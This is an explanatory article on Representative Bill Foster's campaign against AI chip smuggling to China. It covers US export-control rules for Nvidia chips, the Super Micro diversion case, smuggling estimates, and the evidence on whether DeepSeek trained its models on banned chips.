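# Bill Foster on AI chip smuggling, DeepSeek and export-control enforcement

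## Bill Foster and the US controls on AI chips

Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Illinois, believes that advanced AI chips are reaching China illegally in large numbers and that the US government has no reliable way to detect this. He wants the chips to have built-in location verification and, eventually, to stop working without a valid licence. Most of these chips come from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for processors used to train and run AI models.

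Foster holds a doctorate in physics. Before entering politics, he was a business executive and a physicist at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory outside Chicago, according to Scientific American's *Bill Foster* (2026). He also designed several computer chips during his scientific career, Reuters reported in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). In a 2025 talk to AI researchers, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he admitted to spending "more time than I really should have" in the manuals of Nvidia and other firms. This background gives weight to his opinion of what a chip can be made to do, but much less to his opinion of how many chips have been smuggled, which has to be judged from customs records, court files and intelligence.

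Foster sits on the House Science, Space and Technology Committee and the Financial Services Committee, but export-control bills go to the Foreign Affairs Committee, where he is not a member. He is also not on the Select Committee on China, which investigates chip smuggling but cannot send bills to the floor. He has called that committee "my partner in the House", and its Democrats' announcement, *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), gives committee titles for Raja Krishnamoorthi and John Moolenaar but none for Foster. He therefore has to work through other legislators. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, leads the Chip Security Act, the May 2025 bill on verifying where exported chips are, and Foster is the Democratic co-lead. Foster says he agrees on "approximately nothing" with his Senate partner, the Republican Tom Cotton.

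### Why the United States controls the chips

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to users takes additional chips. Computing power ("compute") therefore limits what a developer can do even when the software is not secret. Foster applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He argues that if everyone had the software, the question would become "how many copies of that can you deploy", and the answer would depend on the supply of chips.

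Chips are also easier to control than software, because somebody has to carry them across a border and few countries can make them. Foster counts six or eight countries that hold a choke point. The Netherlands, for instance, has ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits, and Japan supplies light-sensitive chemicals. He wants those countries to share the job of keeping the technology from "basically China, Russia, Iran".

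The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls and licenses exports. Since October 2022 it has tried to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for advanced military and civilian AI, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Foster's aim is close to this, but his fear is more specific. He told Reuters that the United States would one day discover the Chinese Communist Party or its military "busy designing weapons using large arrays of chips".

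There is also a case for selling. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a bureau statement that controlled sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument for sales is that American firms earn the money and Chinese developers keep building with American tools instead of Chinese ones. Policy has swung between these two views, which is why the list of legal chips has changed so often.

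### What Nvidia could legally sell to China

The first broad rules, introduced in October 2022, required a licence for chips that crossed two thresholds at once, one for computing power and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's best chip then, the H100, crossed both. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed about as fast for AI work but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, below the limit of 600. Chinese firms could buy it freely, including DeepSeek, the AI company whose models later alarmed US policymakers.

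In October 2023 BIS closed that opening by dropping the test for links and keeping the one for computing power. That test uses total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in each operation. An H800 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia then made a much weaker chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has fast memory, which is useful for running trained models.

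Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. The administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026.

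A larger change followed on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The H200 computes as fast as the H800 but has better memory and lacks the slowed links. The administration was therefore ready to license a better chip than the H800, which its predecessor had banned in 2023.

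BIS put the decision into law on January 15, 2026, with the rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them except in unusual circumstances. Now it weighs each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 on processing performance and moves data to and from its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800.

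The exporter has to certify a good deal in return:

- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States.
- The Chinese recipient screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
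- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment.

The cap limits shipments to China to half of those to American customers, so if Nvidia has shipped 600,000 H200s in the United States, it may send China up to 300,000. The rule also works against the old practice of designing chips only for China, because a product must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and a chip with no US sales would have a cap of zero.

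The softer treatment covers only exports from the United States. Exports of the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so under this rule they must enter the United States for testing before they go on to China. The government collects its fee through a 25% duty that Trump imposed on January 14 on imports of certain advanced chips.

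Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, remained effectively banned in China. BIS could in principle grant a licence, but the presumption is against it. The B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials worried Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries had been buying Blackwell chips through a gap in the rules. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that such sales need a licence wherever the subsidiary is. Administration officials disagree about whether the gap ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

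The US had allowed sales of the H200, but few had reached China by July 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). But on July 14 Kessler had told the same committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was delaying deliveries by requiring its own import licences. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s only in August, and each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Any H200 in use in mainland China before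 that summer had almost certainly arrived without a licence.

The latest change took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Sales to buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule also restricts renting chips to Chinese firms. As of December 2026, a Chinese company can lawfully buy an H200 under licence and within the cap, but in practice cannot buy a Blackwell.

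### How BIS enforces the rules on paper

Enforcement starts with the exporter, who must determine whether a product needs a licence for a given country and buyer and, if so, apply to BIS. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application. For the H200, BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and committed to routinely checking exporters' certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. But Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

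BIS also publishes lists of parties that exporters cannot deal with freely. A company on the Entity List can receive controlled goods only under a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The Denied Persons List names people and firms that have lost their export privileges, often after a violation. The Unverified List names foreign parties whose good faith BIS has not been able to confirm.

Lists cover only known names, and a shell company can be a week old, so exporters must also know their customers. An exporter breaks the law if it ships with "knowledge" that a violation will follow. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so deliberately ignoring the signs is no defence. BIS publishes examples of warning signs, such as a buyer whose business has no use for the product, an offer to pay cash for something very expensive, or a freight company listed as the final address.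 The controls still apply after the first sale. A reseller in Malaysia who passes a controlled chip on to China without a licence breaks American law even if nobody in the United States took part in the resale. But Nvidia is not to blame for a diversion that it had no reason to suspect, and each intermediary (a reseller, server maker, shell company or data-centre firm) separates it further from the final user.

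US officials also carry out end-use checks, visiting or making inquiries to confirm that an item is where, and with whom, the exporter said it would be. They can do this before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. Checks abroad depend on the host government's cooperation, and BIS has few officers to do them.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose civil fines of $300,000 per violation (now higher after inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also take away a company's right to export. Wilful violations are crimes, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS has its own investigators but cannot prosecute, so it refers criminal cases to the Justice Department. The resulting indictments are some of the best public evidence about smuggling, and they also have political uses.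 After one indictment, the House Select Committee on China published *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*, in which its chairman, Moolenaar, called for the bill that he and Foster both sponsor.

### Four routes to an American chip

A Chinese developer can come to use American chips in four ways, and only one of them is what Foster means by smuggling.

The simplest way for Chinese companies to get US AI chips is to buy them legally. They could buy the H800 until October 2023, the H20 for most of the time since, and the H200 under licence in 2026. They can also stockpile chips before a ban, which stops new sales but does not require anyone to return chips already bought. A Chinese company running a data centre full of H800s in 2026 may therefore have broken no rule.

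Smuggling means getting controlled chips to a forbidden country or user, whether by hidden shipment, false papers or front companies. Foster reduces it to the question "are these deployed where they claim to be?" For example, someone has smuggled a chip if it is listed on paper as being in Singapore but is in Shenzhen.

Finally, a Chinese company that may not buy a Blackwell chip could still rent time on one in another country and use it over the internet, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Only data crosses the Chinese border. The November 2026 rule is meant to bring this remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. Oddly, BIS's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing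 the rule.

The rule requires a licence when a seller knows that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal contestable.

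The routes are not always easy to tell apart. If a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia bought Blackwell chips in 2025 and kept them there, the purchase was either legal or illegal, depending on who is right about the disputed gap. The chips would pass Foster's location check either way, because they are in the place listed in their paperwork. Rented chips would pass for the same reason. A Chinese model trained on Nvidia hardware is therefore not, by itself, evidence of smuggling, and location checks, the part of Foster's programme furthest along, address only one of the four routes. His proposed operating licence, which a chip's owner would have to renew periodically, could reach further, since he would like renewal to depend on reporting what the chips are doing. He had Malaysia in mind there too, saying that with companies setting up in such places, "maybe we should look a little more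 carefully".

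## Foster's claim that chips are being smuggled on a large scale

Foster told Reuters on May 5, 2025, that there were already credible reports of chip smuggling on a large scale, some of them not public. "This is not an imaginary future problem," he said. "It is a problem now". He also expected China to use the chips to design weapons or work on AGI, which he called "as immediate as nuclear technology". He and his colleagues introduced the Chip Security Act ten days later.

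These claims need different kinds of evidence. A single conviction would show that smuggling happens, but not how much, and even a good count of smuggled chips would not show that anyone is designing weapons with them. Foster may well have received reliable information from officials or companies, but readers can't check any of these claims against undisclosed reports. The Reuters story has no detail about who wrote the reports or how many chips they covered.

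### What Foster has said, and when

In October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released its R1 model, Foster told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast that the smuggling of high-end chips into China was a "big problem, almost emergency". He had already drafted legislation. He said a seller delivers chips to Singapore, the buyer promises to use them there, "and then they just sort of disappear". He thought the companies responsible were probably doing it for profit, perhaps with subsidies.

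Foster's evidence for the scale of the smuggling was weak. He recalled a headline, which he thought was in the Wall Street Journal, about AI processors being cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, and said of the Chinese ones, "All of which have, most of which have been smuggled." Low rents don't show that most were smuggled, because Chinese data centres also held chips bought legally, and rents also depend on electricity, subsidies and the number of customers.

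His statements around the launch of the bill in May 2025 were less specific. In the summary of *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling*, an S&P Global podcast by Reynolds (2025), the host, not Foster, calls smuggling a "pressing issue". In the press release published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Foster called the smuggling a national security risk but gave no quantities. In the same release, Moolenaar referred to shell companies and smuggling networks that "fuel the PLA's military advancement" (the PLA is China's armed forces).

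Foster was more specific in his talk to AI researchers soon afterwards. He said there were "famous instances" in which Nvidia had inspected a new data centre in Singapore, found everything in order, and returned a week or two later to find the building empty. He didn't name the data centre or give a date, so the story is hard to check.

In 2026 his reported remarks were mostly about how to stop the smuggling. He gave an interview to MIT Technology Review that November, and the account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) covers whether tracking chips is practical but includes nothing new from him on how many are smuggled. He did not give a figure for the smuggling in any of these remarks.

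### What the courts have seen

By the time Foster spoke to Reuters in May 2025, prosecutors in Singapore had charged three people, one of them a Chinese national, with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The case fits Foster's account of chips vanishing through Singapore, but only loosely. The charge was fraud because Singapore's courts do not try breaches of American export law, and it was not certain that the servers held Nvidia chips.

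American cases followed in November 2025, when the Justice Department announced an indictment over chips that had allegedly gone to China through Thailand and Malaysia, according to the House Select Committee on China. In March 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke of another incident the month before, involving Blackwell chips (Axios, *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, 2026). Moolenaar said in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026) that by April the administration had broken up several smuggling rings within a year. He sponsors the Chip Security Act and has a reason to stress such cases, but the one he said would be the largest export-control violation in American history, over servers from Super Micro Computer, is serious.

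### Following the Super Micro servers

Super Micro is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, an employee; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China.

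The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its chip rules. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang were working with brokers and customers in China and told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as if for that company's own use, Fox News reported. The servers travelled from the United States through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis. The conspirators allegedly had them repacked there in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

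Inspectors still expected to find the machines at the Southeast Asian company's warehouses. Prosecutors say the conspirators filled the warehouses with dummy servers that did not work, so that the manufacturer's compliance staff would think the real ones had never left. An inspector who counted the dummies without switching them on would not have noticed the substitution. Someone also used a hair dryer to alter labels. When the Commerce Department planned an end-use check in December 2025, Sun allegedly helped to stage dummies again, as described in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

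About $510 million worth of the servers date from April and May 2025, according to The Western Journal, citing ABC News. If that is right, they were on their way to China at about the time Foster gave his interview to Reuters.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four conspiracy counts, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026): conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang was a fugitive when the U.S. Department of Justice published *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Super Micro is not a defendant. It says that it cooperated with investigators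 and that the alleged conduct broke its policies. It suspended the two employees and dropped the contractor.

Sun's plea therefore establishes that a conspiracy to smuggle Nvidia-powered servers to China existed. Liaw's part in it and the $2.5 billion total are still allegations, but the plea is enough to confirm Foster's first point, that smuggling was happening when he said it was.

### Nvidia's changing answer

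The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of Nvidia's AI chips being smuggled to China. Singapore's prosecutors had already charged the three suspects by then. The denials continued for months, and others in the industry made them too. Axios noted in March 2026 that the White House had also played down the problem.

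The Super Micro indictment made this position hard to defend. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that the available reporting had contradicted Huang's denials. They asked him to suspend Nvidia's licences to export AI chips to China and to intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*.

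On December 1, 2026, in more than 11 hours of closed questioning by House members, Huang conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He said this happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers and they had supplied finished systems to data centres and cloud providers, and that the final users are "not my customers". Prosecutors describe the same pattern in the Super Micro case.

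Huang did not concede any wrongdoing by Nvidia. In *Jensen Huang hearing*, Mollman and Feldman (2026) report him saying he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". A Justice Department official told them that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But ignoring warning signs is no defence under the export rules, so depending on what warnings it received, Nvidia could in principle be at fault even if it did not believe that a particular customer was cheating.

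Legislators from both parties are asking about Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. One of its former executives, Alice Huang, had a relationship with Jensen Huang, and US intelligence officials reportedly suspect that she has ties to Chinese intelligence. A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the government told Nvidia. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned of only from recent news reports. The legislators' questions are not themselves evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

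Huang's admission carries some weight because it was against his company's interest. It came after Sun's guilty plea, though, and he gave no figure.

### How many chips

The best-known estimate comes from a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The report appeared a month after Foster's interview, so he could not have been citing the published version. Fist is also not a neutral party, since he argued in the same Reuters story that location verification would help BIS decide which chips to investigate.

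The range is so wide because nobody keeps a record of successful smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the trail runs through many companies and countries. An estimate has to start from the known deals and add an allowance for the rest, which is mostly judgement. Suppose that reporters and prosecutors have found deals covering 20,000 chips. If that is half of all smuggled chips, the total is 40,000, but if it is one in 15, the total is 300,000. The starting figure is uncertain too, since two reports may describe the same shipment and a reseller may advertise chips he doesn't have.

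The Super Micro case offers a rough check on this. If a server with eight Nvidia chips costs $300,000, $2.5 billion over roughly two years would buy about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. At that price, the bottom of the think tank's range, 10,000 chips, would cost $375 million. If the alleged scheme handled more than that in 2024, it alone exceeded the low estimate for all smuggling that year.

However, an FBI official announcing the charges spoke only of "hundreds of servers," which would have to cost more than $2.5 million each on average to be worth $2.5 billion. Either many of them were whole racks of chips, which do cost that much, or the official was describing only some of the shipments. If the $2.5 billion includes servers that never reached China, fewer chips were smuggled there than that figure implies.

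Whether this is "large" depends on the comparison. Nvidia took in $17 billion from China in the year to January 2025, according to Reuters, so the alleged total of the Super Micro scheme equals about 15% of one year's declared revenue there. That share is slightly overstated, because a server's price includes parts that Nvidia didn't make. The median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 is also far below the 879,000 that Washington later approved for Chinese buyers in six months. For a single developer, though, 140,000 chips would be a great many, and even 10,000 could be enough for one company to build something important. Foster's "large scale" is a fair description of the likely numbers, but the public evidence for that scale is much weaker than the evidence that smuggling occurs.

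### Weapons and artificial general intelligence

Foster has given several reasons for thinking the chips are dangerous. In the 2024 podcast, he talked about logistics, which he said any general would call the most important thing in winning a war. He said an AGI could track everything both sides control, play out future scenarios and work out where to bomb "to cripple our enemy the most". When he spoke to Reuters, he cited weapons design. In the talk to researchers, he said he did not want AGI under the control of a country where, by his figure, 20,000 people a year disappear into an undocumented court system.

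All of this is prediction, including the weapons work, which Foster expected to come to light "at some point" but did not say anyone had found. The Super Micro charges concern servers for customers in China, but no server is traced to a weapons laboratory in the published accounts. Mast told Axios that Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek "work for the Chinese military", but he was talking about the companies in general, not their use of smuggled chips.

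It is also hard to blame smuggling in particular, because a legally bought H200 would be just as useful to a weapons designer as a smuggled one. If the danger comes from China's total computing power, licensed sales could add more of it than smuggling does. Foster's argument was stronger in 2025, when Chinese firms had no legal way to buy an H100 or anything close to it. It still applies to Blackwell chips, and to military buyers who could not expect a licence for any advanced chip and would have to buy from smugglers.

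## What DeepSeek does and does not show about export controls

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a "reasoning" model, R1, in January 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning, which users could read, before it answers. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese firm that uses AI for high-speed trading and had long tuned its computers for speed.

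DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2,788,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. At an estimated $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This figure, which many people took to be the price of the model, covered only the final, successful run, as Gregory Allen pointed out in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to Congress in April 2025. It left out hundreds of earlier experiments and the cost of running the finished model for users. Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also cited an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

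Washington was alarmed because DeepSeek's models rivalled some of the best American ones with far less computing power, which suggested that China might catch up despite the chip restrictions (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). President Trump called it a "wake-up call", according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Senator John Cornyn said that China might be lying, or might have found a technology that needs fewer chips (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*). Allen thought the coverage was out of proportion because he judged the January 2025 models to be about as good as the best American ones of the previous summer.

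### What Foster has said about DeepSeek

Foster appears to have said very little about DeepSeek by name. Mostly, people writing about him have connected the company to his bill. S&P Global's summary of his May 2025 podcast interview places the reports of smuggling after "news about DeepSeek", but that wording is from Reynolds and S&P, not Foster. The reporter made the link in the Reuters story that month. Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling* mentions DeepSeek only in its own account of the AI race.

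Foster didn't mention DeepSeek in his talk to AI researchers that spring. His closest remark was a general one, "I believe that compute is going to remain very important." Some commentators had drawn the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek, but Foster did not present the remark as a reply to them. He was also interviewed on One Decision, a foreign-affairs podcast, for the episode *What a Nuclear Physicist in Congress Thinks of Trump's AI Strategy*. The episode's description is about the gap between science and policy and includes no remark by him about DeepSeek.

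Foster had an opportunity to speak about DeepSeek on April 8, 2025, when a subcommittee of the House Science Committee, of which he is a member, held a hearing on the company. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarises hearings, lists 16 members who spoke with the witnesses, and Foster is not one of them.

His case does not depend on DeepSeek, since he was already warning about chip smuggling before R1 came out. Other supporters of tighter controls have relied on it much more. Their argument goes roughly like this:

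1. DeepSeek built models close to the best American ones.
2. It used American-designed chips to do so.
3. US rules already banned some of those chips when DeepSeek got them.
4. So enforcement has failed, and the government must tighten it.

Hardly anyone disputes that DeepSeek's models were good or that the company used Nvidia chips. It is much harder to establish whether those chips were banned, and the answer may differ between its early 2025 and 2026 models.

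### Did DeepSeek train V3 and R1 on banned chips?

DeepSeek says it used H800s, which Chinese firms could legally buy until October 2023. It had a reason to say so whether or not it was true, because the H100 was never legal to sell in China and admitting to using H100s would have meant confessing to a breach of American law, as Allen told Congress.

But there is good evidence that DeepSeek did have H800s. Many of its technical improvements compensate for the H800's slow links to other chips, and a company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to develop them. Allen, who credits this point to the analyst Ben Thompson, adds that it shows DeepSeek had many H800s but doesn't rule out its having other chips too.

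Documents that the Select Committee obtained in its Nvidia inquiry also support DeepSeek's account of its hardware. In January 2026 Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the documents described Nvidia's engineers helping DeepSeek get more performance out of H800 chips, MeriTalk reported. Moolenaar meant this as a criticism of Nvidia, since the Chinese military later used DeepSeek's models. But he accepted that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary customer.

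The evidence that DeepSeek had banned chips comes mainly from SemiAnalysis, which cited anonymous industry sources. It estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s. All of these except the H100s, which make up one-sixth of the total, could have been bought legally at some point. The estimate covers all the chips the two companies owned and does not show which chips trained which model. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s. This is possible, since industry sources told Allen that large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024.

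In its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the Select Committee went further and accused DeepSeek of spying for the Chinese state and using chips it should not have had. Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, attributes the figure of at least 60,000 Nvidia chips to SemiAnalysis. The total is the same, so the committee's report adds little independent evidence on this point. Moolenaar said only that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used chips that should never have reached China. Nvidia replied that it follows the government's directions "to the letter", and DeepSeek did not respond.

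The public evidence favours DeepSeek's account of V3, though it doesn't rule out the use of some H100s. The case that DeepSeek used banned chips is a little stronger for R1 but still depends on unnamed sources. The evidence did not justify arguing in early 2025 that these two models proved a failure of enforcement.

### The Blackwell chips

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a new model with smuggled Blackwell chips. Its unnamed sources said smugglers had the chips installed in data centres in countries that allowed the sale, waited for server companies to inspect them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China (Bloomberg Government, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched" (China Money Network, *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia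 Chips*, 2026).

In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official supported part of that story, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, which were "likely" in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. But the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply.

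The next day Huizenga, Foster's partner on the Chip Security Act, told a hearing that Reuters had reported the use of "illegally smuggled" chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). This went further than the official had, and Reuters had written only that the training "could represent" a violation. If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, Huizenga was probably right that they were smuggled, because nobody has reported a US licence to send Blackwells to China.

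In November 2026, Will DePue published technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. An AI model starts as random numbers, which training then adjusts. The pattern of those numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of that pattern remain in the finished model. DePue recovered the traces from publicly released models and searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and layouts for a match.

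DeepSeek's V4-Flash, released in April 2026, matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched one with 152. In a search that size, the best chance match should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of distance from random variation, but the strongest evidence for each Blackwell model was at least 49 sigma. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The official had expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of its American chips, but this one remained.

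DePue's method shows which type of chip created the model's starting numbers. The model was probably trained on the same type, since a company would have little reason to start a large model on Blackwells and then move it to slower chips. But the method cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. It also cannot settle the argument about V3, because the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same pattern.

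DeepSeek almost certainly used Blackwells for V4, but it may have rented them in another country. A model trained that way would carry the same fingerprint as one trained in Inner Mongolia. The only public evidence against the rental explanation comes from The Information's unnamed sources and the unnamed official. Their accounts agree, but outsiders can't tell whether they are independent.

### Other explanations for DeepSeek's success

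Even if DeepSeek used some smuggled chips, smuggling may not explain its success. For V3, the simplest alternative explanation is that Washington wrote the first rule badly. Government sources told Allen that officials had assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. Instead, Nvidia blew tiny fuses inside finished A100s to slow their links, which made them legal to export as the A800. Former officials said the administration knew by December 2022 that these sales were defeating its purpose, but it did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 31, 2023.

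That was a failure of policy, and better enforcement would not have prevented it, because DeepSeek did not violate export controls by having H800s.

DeepSeek was also good at engineering. American companies already knew some of its methods and had kept them quiet, but others were new. Allen rejects the conclusion that chips therefore no longer matter much. If a new technique halves the computing a model needs, a lab with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000, but a competitor with 100,000 chips can adopt the technique too and do what used to take 200,000. The smaller lab is still ten times behind. Efficiency does weaken controls in one respect, because any fixed level of ability, including a dangerous one, then takes fewer chips to reach.

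American companies prefer to stress copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers or judgements of a stronger one. According to Huot-Marchand, OpenAI told the Select Committee that it had "high confidence" DeepSeek had broken its terms of use by doing this, and the committee accused DeepSeek's staff of buying accounts under false pretences. Adam Segal said in an interview published by CFR that the practice seemed fairly widespread in the field. To the extent that DeepSeek relied on distillation, chip controls were aimed at the wrong thing, since the answers travel over the internet as text. But a developer still needs chips to train on those answers. Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025) noted that witnesses at the April 2025 hearing warned against dismissing China's progress as imitation.

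### Are the controls futile?

Benjamin Jensen, a think tank colleague of Allen's, told a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025 that "Export controls have utterly been futile up to this point". Speaking of the controls in general, he argued that Chinese firms kept advancing through loopholes and third countries while American companies lost sales and paid compliance costs.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew nearly the opposite conclusion at the same hearing. She said DeepSeek had bought its chips in the 2023 gap and could no longer buy that kind, and that its chief executive had called access to advanced chips his biggest limitation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*. Allen similarly told the Science subcommittee that the controls were affecting DeepSeek but that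 their impact "could have been so much larger" if the government had acted faster, Nimitz Tech reported.

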